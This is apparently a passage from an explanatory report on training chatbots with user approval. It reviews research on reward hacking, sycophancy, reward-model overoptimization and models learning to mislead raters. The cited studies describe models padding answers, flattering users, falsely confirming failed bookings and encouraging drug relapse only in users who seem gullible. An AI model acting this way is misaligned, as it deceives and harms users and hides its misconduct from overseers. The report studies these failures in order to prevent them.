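The score predicted hearts well, even for the models trained to raise it, where a proxy is most likely to fail. It rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while hearts in live use rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions were too high but fell within the intervals above. A product team could use such a score to reject unpopular candidates before any user sees them.

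The 28% increase in hearts mainly shows that the training worked, since Meta trained the model to earn hearts and then counted them. It doesn't show that the answers improved, and the helpfulness score suggested they got worse. Defenders of the method could reply that this score reflects annotators' guidelines, which may undervalue the warmth users want, and that the experiment was meant to escape those guidelines. That argument is fair for tone but weak for facts and refusals, where Meta itself reported that the reward model performed poorly. It also doesn't justify repeating "bye" four times in a row, which users don't want.

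Evidence that the users themselves were better off with the aggressive version, such as more frequent return visits or greater trust, would help settle the dispute. The paper leaves retention and trust to future work and warns that the reward hacking may raise short-term approval but reduce long-term engagement.

### What came after

Meta's published work on its AI characters was more cautious. Nie and colleagues decided against using predictions of hearts and other reactions as a direct reward. Their paper isn't a judgment on the heart experiment, which it doesn't cite and which appeared after their programme had begun.

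Some of their reasons match what went wrong with the hearts. They found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor favours flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differs widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can therefore score well by detecting the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the response. An 85% success rate on unrelated conversations can hide this weakness. Their predictors also gave too much weight to how happy the user had seemed in earlier turns, which the latest response can't have caused.

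A failed release made the team more cautious. The main reward model, trained on annotators' preferences, scored the twelfth version of the characters above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic but on only 43.7% of internal ones. Among live users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had pushed the model towards outputs for which the reward was unreliable, and it set 65% as the highest safe win rate. However, the fourteenth version reached 68.1% on user traffic and brought one of the largest gains in engagement. After the failed release, the team used predicted reactions only to filter training examples, and did not use predicted hearts at all.

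Other researchers have looked for more informative feedback than a single tap. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), co-written by a Meta researcher, describes training models on users' written follow-ups and longer conversation histories. It reports clear improvements over strong baselines when the models are judged on how well they serve the individual user, but the training used only a fixed set of past conversations. The researchers expect larger gains from a model that keeps learning from its own users, but they didn't test this.

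*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) starts from Meta's heart experiment and replaces the single reaction with many. The team works at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. Their model predicts 39 things a user may do next, such as voicing an insight, complaining, abandoning the session or returning within some days. The team gives each behaviour a positive or negative weight and adds them up. Each behaviour is named, so the team can see which ones a new reward has changed, whereas Meta's researchers had to guess from samples.

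The separate predictions revealed a problem that a single score would have hidden. In simulated conversations, rewarding only the user's agreement produced nearly as large a predicted gain in retention as rewarding the full mixture. With rewards of this kind, the simulated users also wrote shorter messages and showed signs of distress less often. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as people disclosing less rather than feeling better.

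When the team used the mixture to pick the best of several candidate responses, simulated users showed more appreciation and no more distress. But when the team used it as the reward for reinforcement learning, the chatbot's average response grew from 116 words to 253, mostly through padding, and simulated users voiced fewer insights and disengaged more often. Unlike picking, reinforcement learning could lead the chatbot to write responses that nobody had seen when the team chose the weights.

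## Why more approval can mean worse answers

Meta's assistant picked up misplaced goodbyes and Slingshot AI's chatbot picked up padding, although neither team wanted either. Their rewards had little in common, except that each mixed something the team valued with something it didn't. The same is true of almost any user's approval:

approval = quality + everything else that earns approval

User approval depends partly on the quality of an answer and partly on other things users like, including agreement, warmth, length and a confident tone. A thumbs-up doesn't separate the two, and a reward model trained on thumbs-up ratings predicts only their combined effect.

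Choosing the answers with the highest approval therefore favours both parts, and whichever varies more takes the larger share of the gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the second part is random noise unrelated to quality and both parts follow a bell curve:

expected gain in quality = gain in approval × V(quality) / [V(quality) + V(rest)]

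V is the variance, which measures how much something varies from answer to answer. If a model's answers to a question are about equally correct but differ a lot in warmth, V(rest) might be three times V(quality). Then only a quarter of any gain in approval is a gain in quality.

A quarter is still a gain, so noise of this kind can't explain answers that get worse. For that, the two parts have to conflict, as they do when the user is mistaken and the accurate answer contradicts her. The formula then needs the covariance C, which is negative when answers that do well on one part tend to do badly on the other:

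change in quality per point of approval = [V(quality) + C] / V(approval)

Suppose approval is the sum of answer quality, with a standard deviation of 1, and everything else that affects approval, with a standard deviation of 2. If the correlation between the two is −0.4, quality rises by about 0.06 points on average for each extra point of approval. If the correlation is −0.6, quality falls by about 0.08 points. A team that looks only at approval can't tell which case it is in.

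### How a slight preference grows in training

The optimum of reinforcement learning with a policy penalty has a simple formula:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty, so a small β means strong pressure to raise the reward. For example, a model might flatter the user in 20% of its answers to some question, and a reward model might score flattering answers 0.1 higher than candid ones. If the reward model learned from paired comparisons, that gap means raters prefer the flattering answer about 52.5% of the time. The odds of flattery start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and training multiplies them by exp(0.1/β).

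| β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Share of flattery, starting from 20% | Share of flattery, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 22% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 65% | 6.9% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 97% | 60% |

With a penalty weight of β = 0.02, moving from 20% to 97% flattery raises the average reward by 0.077 and adds a penalty of 0.029. At β = 0.1, the same move would add a penalty of 0.145, which exceeds the gain in reward, so the optimum is 40% flattery. Starting from a low rate of flattery delays the increase but doesn't prevent it.

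Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so if the whole gap comes from user feedback, doubling the weight on that feedback has the same effect on flattery as halving β. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses training as the same kind of exponential reweighting. He finds that it improves welfare when the objective is stable and well aligned with quality, but can amplify the error when the reward is wrong. Real training only approximates the optimum, so the percentages in the table are a guide to scale, not forecasts.

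### When training makes a model agree more

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula to work out when training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They give each response that the original model might write a weight of exp(reward / β), and prove that

change in the share of agreeing answers = p (1 − p) (W_agree − W_correct) / W_all

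p is the share before training, and the three W's are the average weights of agreeing answers, correcting answers and all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when W_agree is larger than W_correct. If the model nearly always corrects the user before training, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the change is usually small.

Exponential weights exaggerate the highest rewards. Under strong pressure, a few very high-scoring answers that agree with the user can shift the result towards agreement, even when corrections score better on average. Under weak pressure, the result depends on the average rewards. The researchers prove a similar condition for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the product shows the one with the highest reward.

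They then trace the reward gap back to the raters. They use only the comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, and average the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, its average reward favours agreement if and only if this average is above zero. If the model makes errors, the average has to exceed a margin that grows with those errors.

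The reward can favour correction even when raters tend to prefer a flattering answer to most of the corrections they see. Suppose raters compare one flattering answer with ten equally likely corrections. The flattering answer wins 55% of the time against each of nine clumsy corrections, but only 5% of the time against the tenth, which is kind and clear. Its log-odds of winning are about 0.2 against each of the nine and −2.9 against the tenth. The average is −0.11, so the reward favours correction. A team might therefore reduce sycophancy by giving its raters some corrections that are kind and clear.

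To measure how often reward models favour agreement, researchers took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, increasing N in best-of-N selection made agreement more common. It made agreement rarer on the questions where corrections scored higher, so optimising for reward can also push a model towards the truth. The 128 answers to each question came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what it would write without those instructions.

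Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias toward sycophantic answers is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer answers that repeat it. They haven't tested this idea. If it holds, user feedback rewards sycophancy more than annotator feedback does, because a product's users nearly always rate answers to their own prompts.

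Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = β × ln(W_agree / W_correct), or zero if that is negative

In the flattery example, the penalty comes to 0.1, which cancels the gap and keeps the share of flattering answers at 20%. The researchers prove that, of all the models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the original did, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary training, so it keeps as much as possible of what the reward taught. However, the penalty does not reduce the original model's flattery.

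To apply the penalty, a team has to know whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often only imply what they believe, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. They didn't train a model with the penalty, and their proofs assume unlimited preference data and training that reaches the exact optimum. In earlier experiments that they cite, Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score during best-of-N selection.

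### Errors in the reward model

Those assumptions leave out the mistakes that a reward model makes because it has seen too little data. Gao and colleagues measured their effect in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept climbing, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. With reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

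large model's score = d (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The peak comes at d = exp(a/b − 1). Bigger reward models had a smaller b, so their peak came later. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

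The researchers attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The policy penalty didn't improve the large model's score at any given distance from the starting model. It worked like stopping training early, although the researchers note that this result may depend on their settings.

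Later papers report the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and that correcting for length didn't fix the problem. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a legal model on a proxy reward changed 141 of 320 test answers from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers also grew by 86 words on average and gained citations and legal jargon.

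Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how much pressure a given amount of data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence that the team allows,

achievable gain ∝ √( the smaller of ln M and K )

Once the training pressure K passes roughly ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, more pressure brings no further gain and risks a decline. Increasing the comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 12%. The formula fitted the experiments closely, but they too used a large reward model in place of people.

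Training on approval doesn't always make answers worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount, which still ranks them all correctly. The damage comes from errors that favour particular behaviours. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors are unrelated to quality and huge ones are rare enough, weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model can lead to ever higher quality. If huge errors are more common, a model can receive enormous rewards while staying close to the original and being no more useful. Huge errors seemed rare enough in the two reward models they examined, but they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality.

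Gao and colleagues treated the large model's scores as the truth. They acknowledge that this leaves out a second gap, between what raters choose and what they want. More feedback can narrow the first gap, between the reward model and the raters. But a company that could predict every click perfectly would still have the second gap, which has at least three causes.

### Users who can't check the answer

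The employee who asked about her home office couldn't tell that the chatbot had the tax law wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what training does when raters are in this position. They trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results in three minutes per question or ten per program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness. On tasks the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one of the two question-answering setups and from 30% to 48% in programming. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote faulty programs that still passed the few tests people tried.

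Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how much this result reveals about normal training. They inspected the code and found that the reward model was never given the text that the questions were about. The model under training received only a short extract, which didn't contain the answer in about 87% of cases, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly and learned to sound right instead. When they supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. However, they reran only one of the three setups, without human judges, and training no longer made the newer model worse even without the full text. They still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

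Their criticism weakens the case against annotator feedback, since a company can give its annotators the documents they need. It is less reassuring for a team that trains on user feedback. A user who has never read the tax code, much like a reward model without access to the story, can judge only whether the argument sounds good.

The remedy is to make answers easier to check. A team can show users sources they can open, run programs against thorough tests, or have experts grade a sample of answers. If it can do none of these, it has little reason to treat approval as evidence of correctness.

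### Users who rate before the outcome

Some errors become obvious only after the user has rated the answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant whose users need a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. A customer who rates the conversation straight away is rating how she expects the purchase to turn out. The assistant has influenced that expectation, so it can earn a better rating by overselling the product.

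Liang and colleagues' alternative, hindsight simulation, has a language model simulate the purchase and its outcome before anyone gives a rating. The simulation may be inaccurate, but it doesn't depend on the assistant's claims, so the assistant is no longer rewarded for overselling. They trained one assistant on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, with a language model playing the customer in both cases, and then tested both with 200 people.

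| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that used only the immediate rating would have found practically no difference between the assistants.

The study's task was unusually clear-cut, because a product either met the one requirement or didn't. Advice about a career or a marriage is harder to check, and the researchers say that a simple simulation may not be enough for long chains of consequences. Hindsight can also be one-sided. Buyers in the study found out whether they had chosen well, but people who bought nothing learned nothing new, so they would have had no reason to rate an assistant lower for talking them out of a good purchase.

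For a deployed product, the closest equivalent is a delayed survey. The company could ask the employee about her home-office answer after her accountant has seen the return. Few people will reply, so the replies are more useful for testing a release than for training one. If she has no accountant and nobody ever audits her, waiting won't reveal the mistake.

### Users who want what they later regret

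A user who has just written a furious resignation letter may ask a chatbot whether to send it. She knows the facts better than the chatbot does, and she wants it to say yes. If it does, she gives it a sincere thumbs-up. A month later, she may wish it had told her to wait.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer answers that feel supportive or save face, even when they don't share the belief expressed. Better sources don't help when a user wants to send a resignation letter, because she hasn't misunderstood anything. A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs doesn't apply either, since wanting to resign isn't a false belief. A later survey might record her regret, but people also blame good advice for bad luck, and some users will be glad they sent the letter.

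Someone therefore has to decide which of her judgements should count. A company can decide this in its behaviour standard, or it can ask users in a calmer moment how frank they want the chatbot to be and save the answer as a personal setting. The experiments by Wen's and Liang's teams don't isolate this cause, so there is less evidence about how large its effect is or which remedy works.

### When approval is safer to follow

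This argument fails where approval closely tracks a result that someone can check. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. Rewarding user approval can come close to rewarding correctness if users find out at once whether an answer works, for instance by running a formula on numbers they know. It still won't cover faults that appear only in unusual cases.

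It also matters little when the pressure is weak. At β = 1 in the example above, flattery rises only from 20% to 22%, though training this weakly also captures little of whatever is useful in the feedback. But weak pressure adds up over releases. If a team makes ten updates at β = 1 with the same reward gap, each time using the previous release as the reference model, it multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.1) ten times. Flattery then reaches 40%, the same as after a single update at β = 0.1, but each release shows a rise of only about two percentage points over the previous one.

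## What users reward, and which users can be misled

In the flattery example, raters preferred the flattering answer only 52.5% of the time, yet strong training pressure made nearly every answer flattering. How much real users prefer agreement varies a good deal with who they are and what they are asking about. A model can also gain more reward by misleading some users than by misleading others.

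### How often people prefer the answer that agrees

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that all five deferred to users. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Companies have since replaced these models, but later work builds on the study's search for a cause in the training data.

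In one study, GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful response. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being picked. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices held out from its training data, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

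Because the crowdworkers rewarded both agreement and truth, training on their choices had mixed effects. When the researchers optimised responses against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy became more common and others rarer. The same reward model yielded more truthful responses when they added a user's request for the truth to the conversation it scored. It could apparently distinguish many truthful responses, but without that request it didn't always score them highest.

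The regression counted any match with the user's views, including cases where the user was right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separate agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. Their AI grader judges whether the user's claim is valid and scores each response from 0, for a strong challenge, to 6, for explicit validation. The grader matched the majority view of three of the paper's authors on 92% of 299 examples.

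The team at Meta applied the grader to three datasets: HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and one from Chatbot Arena. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries and is meant to capture differences in values. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two models and vote for the better one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
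|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers playing the part of users | Visitors to a public site | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred response agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin for agreement when a factual claim was valid | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Margin for agreement when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

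The margin is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the response that agreed more, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less. Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. Where the two responses differed, people preferred the one that agreed more about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52.5% of the time in Community Alignment. A 59% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36, more than three times the gap in the flattery example.

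Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude, however, that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the simple claim that people teach models to flatter them. Their conclusion fits the crowdworkers better than the Chatbot Arena voters. Of the kinds of claim the paper lists, the voters favoured agreement most for invalid claims about morals or other people. Their margin for agreement also rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes topics to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while the crowdworkers' margin fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

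Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three datasets to the situation of a company that wants to train on user feedback, because visitors vote on answers to their own questions and follow no guidelines. The result fits Shapira and colleagues' suspicion that people reward agreement more when the belief is their own. But the datasets also differ in their questions and the models that answered, so the comparison can't isolate that cause.

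If most users in the data are right, a reward model may learn to favour agreement in general, including with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the mix of valid and invalid claims before training and rebalancing it. They didn't train a model on the choices people made in these datasets, so they haven't shown how much sycophancy those preferences would produce or how much of it rebalancing would prevent.

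### Votes for style and length

Chatbot Arena's votes depend on presentation too. In 2024 the site's operators added differences in length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, to the statistical model that turns votes into a ranking. Length affected votes more than formatting did, and several models changed rank after the adjustment. The adjustment isn't perfect, because a longer answer sometimes wins by containing more of what the visitor needed.

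The margin of 23.4 points may include some votes that had little to do with agreement. The two answers in a vote usually come from different models, so the one that agrees more may also be longer, better laid out or written by a more capable model.

Meta's Llama 4 set off a public dispute about what the votes measure. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it advertised second place on the leaderboard. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that rank, but Meta had released a different version for download. The site's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many customised versions. When the released version joined the leaderboard, it ranked outside the top 30.

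A gap that large between two versions of one model suggests that tuning for conversation can win many votes. We can't tell how much of it came from style alone, because Meta didn't publish all the differences between the versions. A company that asks its own users to choose between two answers can limit the influence of length by pairing answers of similar length, or by controlling for length in its analysis, as the operators did.

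### Advice about users' own conflicts

In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the usual ways of measuring sycophancy, such as asking a model "Are you sure?", and found no study that measured how people perceive the answers. They argue that a term such as "agreeableness bias" would be more accurate when researchers haven't measured this.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done or plan to do, then studied the effect of such endorsement on 2,405 people.

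On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48% higher. This probably means 48 percentage points, or a rate of about 87%, because the article's chart shows differences from the human rate. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of harmful or dishonest plans, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work.

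The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers had lost the vote, which set the human endorsement rate at 0%. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. That figure measures how often models excuse behaviour that this forum condemned, and a friend of the writer might excuse much of it too. When the researchers replaced the forum's verdict with crowdworkers' judgements, their conclusion held.

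In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved. On a seven-point scale, participants who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people read a single reply about an imagined conflict. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants whose actions had been disapproved of apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose actions had been endorsed.

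A company that collected ratings from these participants would have kept the endorsing version. Across the experiments, people rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and reported a 13% higher likelihood of using it again.

Participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This suggests that users often don't notice sycophancy when it favours them. Batzner and colleagues are right that researchers should ask users, but someone outside the conversation still has to judge whether the chatbot's agreement was warranted.

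The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't separate the effect of endorsement from that of disapproval. Cheng and colleagues explain that people tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, so some participants may have been right. All the participants lived in the United States, and most measures record what people said they would do after one conversation. The study gives good evidence that endorsement changes how people see a conflict and that they like it, but weaker evidence of lasting harm.

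### Keeping warmth without false agreement

A team could overreact to these results and train its model to be cold. Someone who describes a bereavement may need comfort more than analysis, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't count it as sycophancy when a model acknowledges a user's experience appropriately. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice from existing preference datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but the paper found no difference in indirect suggestions for action or in acceptance of the user's framing. Some of what people rewarded may have been harmless kindness.

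In an experiment with 804 participants, Cheng and colleagues tested tone separately by writing the endorsing and disapproving replies in both a warm, human style and a neutral, machine-like one. Whether the reply endorsed the participant's actions affected how far participants felt in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, but style made no significant difference to either. A model can therefore disagree warmly, and making it sound colder is unlikely to correct its advice.

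Warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a *Nature* paper in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' own experiment shows how this could happen even when an AI judge replaces human raters. They asked an AI model to write grading rules for 20 desirable qualities. The rules for supportiveness penalised responses that "challenge the user's position", and the rules for social harmony rewarded responses that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

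The team then used each set of rules as the reward for training a small Llama model. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rules for the opposite qualities. The effect is modest, and the researchers had chosen qualities likely to produce it. Another 20 qualities, chosen at random, raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. A team that writes "be supportive" into its grading rules should still check whether the rules also lower scores for responses that correct users.

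### What Claude's users rated highly

Participants in an experiment know that researchers are watching, and they have less at stake than someone who opens a chatbot in a crisis. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, adopt value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values.

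A small Claude model first screened out conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical work. A stronger model then rated the risk in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of these ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

The approval rates come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The approval rate is the share of these clicks that were thumbs-up.

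| What the conversation might distort | Example of a severe case | How often severe cases occurred | Approval when the risk was moderate or severe | Approval when the user seemed to have been affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
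| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases are rare overall, but risk is much higher on some topics. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least moderate risk, compared with under 1% of those about software. Users mostly invited the risky responses by asking Claude to write a message for them or to judge whether they were wrong, and they seldom pushed back.

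All three kinds of risky conversation drew more approval than average, and the pattern held across topics. It resembles the resignation letter case. But some users returned to the same conversation with regrets after sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Approval in these cases was below average.

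That fall in ratings is less informative than it looks. The researchers could identify these cases only from what users wrote, and they often relied on expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising. The cases also leave out users who acted on the advice, regretted it and never came back.

Users who had come to believe something false showed it differently, with remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". Some then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most said they still held the belief. Their approval stayed above average. Waiting before asking for a rating would help when a user comes to regret a message, but not when she still holds a delusion.

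Anthropic cautions in its summary of the research that users who give feedback may not represent all its users. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more candid reply. Someone who trusts Claude enough to ask it what to do with her life may rate everything it writes highly. The study therefore shows that approval and risk occur together, but not whether the risky responses caused the approval.

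The share of rated conversations with at least a moderate risk rose during the year, most noticeably from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. One possible explanation they suggest is that as a model makes fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer to report, so emotional conversations make up more of the feedback. In that case, a reward model retrained on recent clicks would learn more from those conversations, even if users behaved exactly as before.

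The researchers also tested whether a reward model would favour risky responses. They had Claude write thousands of test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw such a response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each one 32 times, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses picked the best answer. The share of risky responses changed little when the reward model had more answers to choose from. It favoured risky responses less than the thumbs ratings would suggest, but did little to discourage them.

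An AI grader decided which responses were risky and sometimes classified near-identical ones differently, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The prompts were also artificial. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a general reward for honesty and harmlessness will cancel out a reward based on raw approval.

### When only a few users can be misled

Training with a reward model that learns only from average approval might give a chatbot the same bad habit with every user, but a chatbot that can tell users apart can learn a habit that is harder to detect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, on thumbs ratings from users simulated by a second language model. After each round, they trained the chatbot towards the best-rated replies and away from the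 worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations.

The experiments used four kinds of setting. In the therapy setting, a user wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs, and liked replies that encouraged it. In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. In the third setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky for the first time. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

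The chatbot behaved well at first in almost all of these settings, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to earn ratings. It encouraged drug use and agreed with extreme political opinions. It also told users that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip to keep the failure from coming up. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

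Most people who talk to a therapy chatbot would probably not reward it for encouraging a relapse. The researchers therefore changed the therapy setting so that only some users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot could read a short description of each user, which hinted at whether the user was independent, or gullible and reliant on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sound advice. It learned this even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

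The reward leads to this result because 98% of users approve less when the chatbot encourages them and the other 2% when it doesn't, so only a chatbot that tells the two groups apart can please both. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves in the conversation.

Such behaviour is hard to detect in averages. Suppose that emotional conversations make up 5% of a product's traffic and that the model misleads 2% of the users in them. It then misleads the user in one conversation in 1,000. An employee who reads 1,000 conversations chosen at random has a 37% chance of seeing none of these, and the product's approval rate may well have gone up. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users showed no change on public tests for sycophancy. When the researchers had a similarly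 trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data didn't reliably solve the problem.

The simulated users rewarded harmful replies because Williams and colleagues had set them up to do so. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are or how real ones would react. The researchers call one of their settings unrealistic, and say that a trial with real users would be costly and ethically difficult. They argue that the result still matters as long as a small minority of real users gives such feedback.

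Sharma and colleagues found signs of at least moderate vulnerability, such as acute distress or a major upheaval in the user's life, in about 2% of the Claude conversations they studied. The risk of distorted beliefs, values or actions was higher in those conversations. But a person in distress may well prefer honest advice, so the 2% figure isn't an estimate of how many users would reward a model for misleading them.

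A model can also treat users differently without any training on their feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, thousands of messages that invited agreement with a doubtful claim. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Another person's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

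The users in this test were synthetic, so the percentages don't predict how often a real product would go wrong. But the effect went in the same direction for all 14 models, and it affects any company that stores users' preferences instead of training on them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a product could summarise a profile differently, or leave it out, when a question calls for factual correction. To answer the employee's question about her home office, the chatbot needs to know that she is salaried, but not that she dislikes being told she is wrong.

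## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The update flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is the best-known case of a model getting worse after a company added user feedback to its training reward.

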